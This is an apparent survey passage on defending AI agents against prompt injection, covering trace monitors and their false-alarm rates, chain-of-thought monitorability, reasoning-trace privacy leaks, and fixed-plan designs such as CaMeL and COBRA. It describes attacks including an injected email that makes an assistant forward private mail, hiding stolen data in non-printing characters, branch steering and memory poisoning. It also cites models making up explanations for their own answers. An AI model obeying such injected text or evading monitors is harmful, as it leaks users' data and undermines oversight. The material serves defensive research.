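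An early warning is less valuable if software can hold each tool call until a check is complete. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a system that does this for agents that operate a computer screen, without reading any reasoning. It checks whether a proposed action serves the user's request, avoids unauthorised consequences and contributes to the task. If the action fails this check, DeAction explains the problem to the agent and lets it try again. In live tests, DeAction reduced attack success rates by more than 90%. Reading the trace early matters more when the reasoning itself can do damage, for example by exposing a secret.

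### Comparing the plan with the request

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source defences from Meta. One of them, AlignmentCheck, audits an agent's reasoning. A second language model, prompted with a few worked examples, receives the user's request and the record of the run so far, including the reasoning, tool calls and output. The model looks for contradictions and for steps that no longer serve the user's goal, and LlamaFirewall stops the run if it finds any. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* recommends the method for injections that look harmless in isolation.

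Suppose the stranger's email asks the assistant to "archive" five messages at an outside address. A filter that reads only the email might treat it as an ordinary office request. AlignmentCheck would compare the assistant's plan to forward private mail with the user's request to answer urgent messages. It needs to detect only that the user never asked for an archive, not that the email is an attack.

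AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that audits an agent's reasoning, detected 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news article about the release. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%. LlamaFirewall also filters incoming text, so this reduction can't be attributed to AlignmentCheck alone. Chennabasappa and colleagues called the reasoning audit "still experimental", although Meta already used LlamaFirewall in production.

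The comparison works best when the request is specific. If the user had told the assistant to deal with the inbox however it saw fit, archiving five messages might look reasonable. An attacker can also present the harmful action as a required step in the user's task. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to do this. AlignmentCheck is itself a language model that reads text the attacker may have influenced.

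### How many alarms are real

A 2.5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but most email contains no attack. If a share π of runs contains an attack, and a detector catches a share *d* of attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless runs, the share of alarms that are real is

P(attack | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies AlignmentCheck's reported rates to 10,000 runs, assuming that they hold for whole runs outside Meta's dataset.

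| Runs that contain an attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 830 | 225 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 248 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 250 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 250 | 0.3% |

If one run in a thousand contained an attack, staff would have to investigate about 30 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, a thirtieth of the reported rate. Checking every step makes this harder. If each check had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the detector would interrupt 22% of harmless ten-step runs.

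Published precision, the share of alarms in a test that are real, can hide this problem. DeAction's precision was 89.9% with its best model, but 44% of the actions in the test were misaligned. It caught 76.8% of those, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the rest. At those rates, if only one action in a thousand were misaligned, about 1% of its alarms would be real.

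Guan and colleagues chose their score because it doesn't change with the frequency of the behaviour. That makes it suitable for comparing monitors but not for deciding whether one is practical to use. At its reported rates, AlignmentCheck would score 0.81 (0.83 × 0.975) whether 79% or 0.3% of its alarms were real.

Detectors that read tool results instead of traces also raise false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that released detectors at their default settings flagged a fifth of harmless tool results. One classified a message confirming a password change as an injection with full confidence. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), probes with standard training flagged most harmless cases that closely resembled attacks.

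A second check on the flagged runs can remove many false alarms. If one run in a thousand were an attack, and the second check had the same error rates as AlignmentCheck but made its mistakes independently, about half of the remaining alarms would be real, and the two checks together would catch 69% of attacks. But two language models that read the same trace will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second check should have information the first one lacks.

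### A two-stage detector at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Uber has used to monitor coding agents for over ten months. It collects each user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and details of the installed software. GPT-4o first screens every session and dismisses the clearly harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest and can inspect a tool's source code, look up known attacks and check company policy.

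The researchers compared it with LlamaFirewall and two other detectors on AgentDojo and on ADR-Bench, their own set of tasks based on Uber's experience.

| | Attacks detected | False alarms | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench, ADR | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ADR-Bench, LlamaFirewall | 8 of 42 | 40 of 260 | $0.459 | 93.8 s |
| AgentDojo, ADR | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 | $0.012 | 18.5 s |
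| AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall | 37 of 38 | 21 of 55 | $0.012 | 11.4 s |

This doesn't clearly test AlignmentCheck, because Li and colleagues describe their LlamaFirewall setup as a prompt classifier with handwritten rules and don't mention the reasoning audit. They also designed ADR-Bench themselves. Their ablation tests removed the first stage and each of the second stage's sources of information, but not the agent's reasoning, so the results don't show how much the trace contributed. Removing access to source code lowered the detection rate from 67% to 57%, which suggests that much of the useful evidence was outside the trace.

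Without the first stage, a quick screening, the detection rate rose to about 80%, but there were two false alarms and the cost rose by 29%. The screening had therefore dismissed some real attacks that a full investigation would have caught.

A detector that raises no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, if one session in a thousand contained an attack, only about one alarm in 18 would be real. At Uber, analysts judged that 49% of the alerts they reviewed were false, often because the agent had been working through a large codebase. Another 17% were genuine detections of harmless activity, such as the company's own security tests. The remaining 34% were real problems, most often exposed passwords or keys, so the figures don't show how many injection alerts were real.

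At the benchmark's cost per task, checking Uber's 10,000 daily sessions would cost about $240 a day, not counting the analysts' time. But the system collects its records once an hour, so it may discover an attack long after the email has gone out. Uber uses a separate, simpler filter to block passwords before a prompt reaches the agent.

*AgentTracer* (2026) also works from logs, comparing the agent's recorded intentions with what it did. It detected 97.34% of injections on average across two benchmarks and located where the hostile text entered the run in 94.17% of cases. Some of its errors came from misread reasoning, and others from agents that strayed from the user's request without being attacked. Any detector that compares plans with requests will have trouble with the second kind, because an agent that misunderstands its task can look much like a hijacked one.

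### Whether the trace can be trusted

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, separate two qualities of a useful trace. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on both when solving hard problems, but Emmons and colleagues warn that their method doesn't test models trying to evade a monitor.

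Hao and colleagues planted thoughts in the reasoning trace and found that text there can change the answer, which is one reason to take traces seriously. Their experiment doesn't show that the trace contains everything that affects the answer, and models can sometimes act without the trace showing it.

Models in the same experiment often made up an unrelated reason when asked to explain themselves, which is an argument for reading the original trace instead. Hao and colleagues also found strong activity in parts of the models' internal state associated with flattery and deception while the models wrote these explanations. They counted an explanation as honest only if it stated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the true rates of disclosure may be somewhat higher.

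Follow-up questions can still help if the monitor reads the reasoning behind the reply. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models whether they had, for example, relied on a hint or done something "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the new reasoning than when they could read only the new answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. A hijacked agent would still have the hostile email in its context during the follow-up, and the email might affect that reasoning too.

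Longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests, so the extra length behind Wu and colleagues' inverse scaling also gives a monitor more evidence. Guan and colleagues suggest replacing a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Longer traces may not be easier to monitor when an attacker causes the extra length, as in OTora, because irrelevant calculations give a monitor more to read without revealing more about the agent's intentions.

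Training can also affect how informative a model's traces are. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable text whatever it is about to do. OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning and has published some of its monitorability tests. Monitorability did not fall much over two of its large training runs, but two runs are too few to rule out a decline with more training.

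Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models', with more jargon. Technical errors had also let training directly influence the content of its reasoning in a small fraction of episodes. On maths and physics questions with known solution methods, a language model could still find the method in Mythos 5's reasoning about as often as in other Claude models'. The denser style may therefore be more of a problem for human readers than for automated ones, at least in mathematics.

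The UK AI Security Institute, which had full access to the reasoning, expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it was harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but rated it about as easy to monitor as the earlier Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. The institute tested a model carrying out a harmful side task, not an agent obeying a stranger's email, and it listed substantial limitations.

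### Private data in the trace

A reasoning trace that helps a security team may also contain the information the team is trying to protect. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning of models acting as personal agents frequently contained sensitive user data. An injection could extract this data, or the model could accidentally repeat it in its answer. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more cautious in their answers but also increased the amount of private data in their reasoning.

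*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found a similar pattern with protected records about other people. Turning thinking on cut Qwen3 8B's leak rate from 55% to 42% of answers, but 65% of its full replies, which include the reasoning, leaked a record. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers but did so in half of its full replies. Across models, 3–49% of full replies contained protected information only in the reasoning.

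Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks. Most models also reasoned in English, sometimes translating German, French or Italian records. A filter that searches the trace for the original wording would presumably miss the translations.

Reasoning does not always make the visible output safer. In *Loose Lips* (2026), agents disclosed private information in conversations with other agents, and the reasoning versions of Qwen models generally leaked more than the versions without reasoning. The results for the 4B pair suggest that other factors also affect how much a model leaks. An email assistant could therefore leak data in its replies to another company's assistant even if nobody else can read its trace.

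### Who should see the trace

Developers can use full traces to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, often several times, before finalizing it.

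From a pass or fail result alone, the attacker would learn only that an injection hadn't worked. The trace can show whether the agent overlooked the text, recognised it as hostile, or planned to obey it and then got stuck, and each calls for a different revision. In one attack found this way, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and used the traces to improve its monitoring. It doesn't report how much worse the attacker would have done without the traces.

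OpenAI calls its private access to the reasoning an "asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers. Publishing the traces would remove much of that advantage and help attacks such as UDora and H-CoT, which start from a model's own reasoning. A service can't easily show traces to users while hiding them from attackers, because someone targeting another person's assistant can open an account on the same service and study how it responds to a draft email.

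A user who sees in the trace that the assistant plans to forward private mail can stop it, and might learn of an attack that doesn't appear in the final answer. But few people will read pages of dense reasoning for every batch of email, and a trace shown on a shared screen or copied into a support request could reveal what the messages contained. For routine use, asking the user to confirm the recipient before sending would protect most users better than showing the full trace.

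Auditors have the strongest case for full access, because they need to check whether a company's account of its model is accurate. Without full access, they can study only part of the market. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because they couldn't read or edit the reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) retrieved stored reasoning through a service provider and found that for some models it was a paraphrased summary, while 5 of 122 measurements had no reasoning text. A summary may leave out the sentence that shows where an injection took effect, and an auditor who has only the summary can't tell whether anything like that is missing.

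A company that hosts a model could run the detector on the full trace and send its business customers only the alarms, each with a short explanation. The company behind the email assistant would then benefit from the trace without storing it, but would have to trust the host's detector. An independent auditor could test that detector with planted attacks and ordinary mail.

Full traces need to be protected as carefully as the mailbox. Uber removes passwords and keys from its records where it can, encrypts the data in transit and allows only security staff to access it. It keeps the records for 13 months, which helps investigators trace old attacks but also means a thief could steal more data.

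## Tests of agents that fix their plan before reading outside data

A monitor that reads traces can act only after hostile text has entered the agent's context. Other designs use planning to keep that text from influencing which actions the agent chooses. The agent decides on its tool calls when it has seen only the user's request, and ordinary software then runs them, so nothing the agent reads later can add a step.

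Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this approach plan-then-execute. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that can do less. Their guiding principle is that untrusted text an agent has read should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

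### The email assistant with a fixed plan

In a ReAct loop, the assistant fetches six emails, reasons about them and chooses its next call. If the stranger's email manipulates that choice, the call can use any tool the assistant has, with any arguments.

Under plan-then-execute, the assistant writes its plan before it fetches anything. For a request to answer urgent mail, the plan might be:

```
for message in fetch_unread():
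    if reader("Is this urgent?", message) == "yes":
        text = reader("Draft a reply", message)
        send_reply(message.sender, text)
```

Here "reader" is a language model without tools. However persuasive the email is, the stranger's instruction to forward the last five messages now has no effect, because the plan contains no forwarding step and the software won't add one.

The stranger can still try to get the email classed as urgent. If that works, the plan sends the stranger a reply written by a model that has just read the hostile text. If the model can also see the rest of the mailbox, it could include the private messages in the reply, and the stranger would get them without adding a step to the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such an attack, in which the assistant hides the stolen information in non-printing characters, so even a user who checks every draft might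 miss it.

In the plan above, the reader sees only the message it is answering, which blocks this route but also prevents it from looking up the figure the colleague needs before noon. A developer could add a search step to the plan, but would then have to worry about what the search returns and who receives it.

Restrictions on tool calls also can't stop the assistant from repeating false information. If the stranger's email falsely says that a meeting has moved, the assistant may tell the user that it has. Finally, the protection fails if an attacker can change the plan or something the planner reads before writing it.

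### How CaMeL works

Much of the testing of this idea involves CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has three parts, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it:

1. A planner, which is a language model, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a Python program containing all the tool calls and the conditions for making them.
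2. A second language model, the quarantined model, reads untrusted data when the program asks it to. It has no tools, and the planner never sees its output, which goes into a variable.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and which other values it depends on, and checks this record against a security policy before each tool call.

The record is meant to deal with the altered reply. If the quarantined model drafts a reply to the stranger using both the stranger's email and a private message from the colleague, a suitable policy would block the call because the stranger has no right to read the private message. A draft based only on the stranger's email would pass.

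CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can choose actions only by following paths in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which path the agent takes, as when the reader decides whether a message is urgent, but it can't add a new path. Protection for the contents of a call depends on CaMeL's policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their tests measure only the effect of fixing the plan.

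The guarantee depends on a clean request, honest tool descriptions (because the planner reads them) and a correct interpreter. The request isn't clean if the user has pasted in text from an attacker's website. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can keep labeling a value as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as dynamic typing make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

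The guarantee doesn't depend on how long the planner reasons. Whether the planner writes 100 tokens or 16,000, it can't see the stranger's email, so the email can't change its plan. Longer reasoning may produce a better plan and so complete more tasks. The quarantined model does read the email, and extra reasoning might help it resist manipulation, but if it fails, it can only return a bad value to a program that is already written.

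### When one agent instructs another

The assumption that the request is clean can fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague over Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and added the email to its plan.

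The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacked cases per model. Using ordinary CaMeL on every agent cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the attacks that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another in this way. With separate channels, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

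### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. An attack success rate on it means little without the share of user tasks completed, because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *SecureGARD*, Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used CaMeL as a baseline for their own system and found a much larger reduction. The table gives their results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. Tool Filter is a simpler defence in which the agent commits at the start to a set of tools but not to the order in which it uses them.

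| Model and defence | AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 37.3% | 27.3% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Tool Filter | 41.0% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL | 33.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD | 61.6% | 0% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, none | 69.9% | 2.8% | 69.6% | 2.2% |
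| Qwen3.8-Flash, Tool Filter | 49.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, CaMeL | 30.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD | 69.8% | 0% | 21.2% | 0% |

Without an attack, CaMeL cut Qwen3.8-Flash's completion rate on AgentDojo from 87.3% to 29.1%. A difference in set-up may partly explain why the other report was more favourable. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of what each tool returns. They say the original CaMeL tests needed these descriptions too. Xiong and colleagues don't mention adding them.

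How much a fixed plan lowers task completion also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, which contains industrial maintenance tasks without attacks. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered completion for those two by less than one further point. Results from a model as old as GPT-4o-mini therefore probably overstate how much a fixed plan reduces a current agent's completion rate.

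Strong models also leave fewer successful attacks for the defence to prevent on AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in the multi-agent version, and only 1.5% of those on Fable 5 did. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's attacks and shouldn't be taken as evidence of general robustness.

### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds

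AgentDojo is a favourable test for fixed plans because few of its tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only six such tasks out of 97. In a typical AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file, and the agent can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money.

All 60 tasks in AgentDyn need replanning. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. An agent that ignores every outside instruction can't finish them. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with either model, so its 0% attack success rate there is uninformative.

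How much an agent loses by fixing its plan first depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a message says. The plan needs some flexibility, for example to notify a user's regular collaborators before the agent has identified them, but a loop can provide it. An agent that queries databases loses more, since it can no longer check whether the results answer the question. For a file assistant, even a short list of permitted commands may allow too much, because an injection could use the commands for finding and moving files to put sensitive documents on a public drive.

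*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user leaves open. The user may specify the action and all its details, specify the action but leave details to outside content, or ask the agent to do whatever that content says. Attacks on the defences it tested were much more successful with requests of the last kind. A strict fixed plan can't serve such requests, because the steps are in the untrusted text. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the morning's emails require, for example, the developer has to choose between having it refuse the task and letting the emails influence the plan.

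### SecureGARD and its zero

SecureGARD is an attempt to avoid that choice. The agent may revise its plan, but software checks every proposed call against rules about what each type of action requires. The software then runs the call, rejects it, or delays it until the agent establishes a missing fact. In Xiong and colleagues' example, the user wants a payroll file sent to Dora, and an injected email supplies an attacker's address, described as already verified. The rules require a verified recipient, so the software delays the call while the agent looks up Dora's address. The two addresses don't match, so the software blocks the call.

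The researchers observed no successful attacks on any of five models on AgentDojo. Task completion under attack ranged from 28.0% to 69.8%, depending on the model. If the 477 attacked cases per model are treated as independent, this result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.6%. The completion rates without attacks seem to cover all 97 AgentDojo tasks, including those from which the system learned some of its rules. That overlap can't explain the absence of successful attacks on AgentDyn and another benchmark, where the researchers used the same rules unchanged.

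It is less clear that the rules brought the attack success rate to zero. SecureGARD also cleans tool results before the agent reads them, and with GPT-4o-mini it altered at least one result in 421 of the 477 cases. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 cases. The rules rejected or delayed such actions in 13 cases, and the agent carried one out in 26, though it never completed the attacker's goal. Some cases involved more than one proposal. When Xiong and colleagues removed the rule that ties actions to the user's goal, the attack success rate rose to 1.7%, still far below the 27.3% without any defence. Most of the protection against these attacks therefore seems to come from cleaning the text, which an attacker can try to get around by rewording the attack.

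SecureGARD also greatly reduced task completion on AgentDyn. With Qwen3.8-Flash, completion under attack fell from 69.6% to 21.2%, while attack success fell from 2.2% to zero. Few companies would accept that tradeoff if attacks really succeeded only 2.2% of the time without the defense, but a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the benchmark's standard injections do.

### Adaptive attacks

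Xiong and colleagues used the benchmarks' official attacks and report no adaptive ones. AutoDojo shows that adaptive attacks can get past defences that stop standard ones. Its attacker is a language model that writes an injection, learns only how many of a set of user tasks it hijacked, considers why earlier versions failed, and tries again within a small budget. PIGuard, a classifier that detects injections, blocked every standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent did the same against adaptive attacks. Progent restricts which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, so it doesn't need to recognise an injection.

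A fixed plan should also hold up well against reworded injections that try to add steps, because the planner never reads any version of them. An adaptive attacker would do better to target what untrusted data can still influence, such as the contents of a reply or the choice between branches.

### Steering the agent within its plan

Agents that operate a computer screen need plans with many more branches, which gives an attacker more to exploit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. The planner can't see the screen, so it must anticipate login pages, pop-ups and failed clicks. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

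This defence also lowers performance considerably. Foerster and colleagues report that the system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That is 62 of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of the 109, or 28%.

The researchers also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, which adds no instruction. Most browsing plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker puts a fake notice inside an advertisement. Following its plan, the agent clicks on the notice and lands on the attacker's website. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped this for simple image adverts but not for more elaborate ones. Images altered using gradients got past the strongest check, which used an independent model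 to confirm the first model's reading of the screen. Because the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan, this is a much harder test than AgentDojo's standard injections.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested 74 attacks that reach a harmful result through steps the agent might legitimately take. 67 succeeded against a ReAct agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, which fixes its plan before reading outside data. Fixing the plan made almost no difference, but the benchmark concentrates on attacks that a fixed plan isn't meant to stop. Another 51 attacks, from a different benchmark, tried to make the agent act outside its plan, and CaMeL-NOVA stopped all of them.

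Only a small group of the 74 attacks tried to add an action outside the plan, but a puzzling 89% of those succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. Zingrillo and colleagues counted any run with the harmful outcome as a success, so perhaps the plan already contained a step that could produce it.

Before the agent sees the screen, the researchers' own system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch of the plan, such as which websites the agent may contact and which values it may send. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless runs. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded.

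COBRA needs a description of what each website can do. On a different benchmark, where it had only a list of permitted sites, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. COBRA's limits can also block reasonable requests. In 11 tests, a simulated user told the agent to use the delivery address on file, and the agent stopped every time because it couldn't treat the record as trustworthy. On general computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% in a ReAct loop and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

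### Attacks on stored plans and memory

COBRA's security argument assumes that the attacker can't modify the plan once the planner has committed to it. Some agents keep their plans and histories on the user's device or with an outside storage provider, where an attacker may be able to modify them. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker can write to that store but can't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code.

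Researchers attacked two web agents, Browser-use and Agent-E. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into steps, and the attacker adds steps to that plan. An unrelated addition, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search, usually failed because the planner compares the plan with the request as it goes along. A chain of plausible steps worked better, such as finding restaurants that serve the dish, looking up the user's address to see which is closest, and then sending the address to the attacker's site. Such chains raised the success rate for stealing private data by 17.7%. Corrupting the plan succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt injections.

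Agent-E reviews and adjusts its plan after every step, so this wasn't a test of a strictly fixed plan. A strict design might do worse, because its software runs whatever the plan contains and no model reviews the plan later, when it could notice a step that doesn't belong. Developers would need to store the plan where only the planner can write to it, or have the software check before each step that the plan hasn't been altered, much as Anthropic does with Claude's stored reasoning.

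An attacker may not need access to the memory store to plant instructions in it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes injections that an agent reads in one session and saves to its memory, where they influence later sessions. If a planner consults that memory before it writes a plan, a stranger's email from last week can influence today's tool calls, even though the planner never reads today's email. Chu cites an attack, MINJA, that planted such entries through ordinary queries with an injection success rate of 98.2%. Chu also cites a study in which planted memories redirected an agent's actions in later tasks. A developer could treat memory as untrusted and let only the quarantined model read it, but the planner could then no longer use what it had learned about the user. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that persist from one session to the next.
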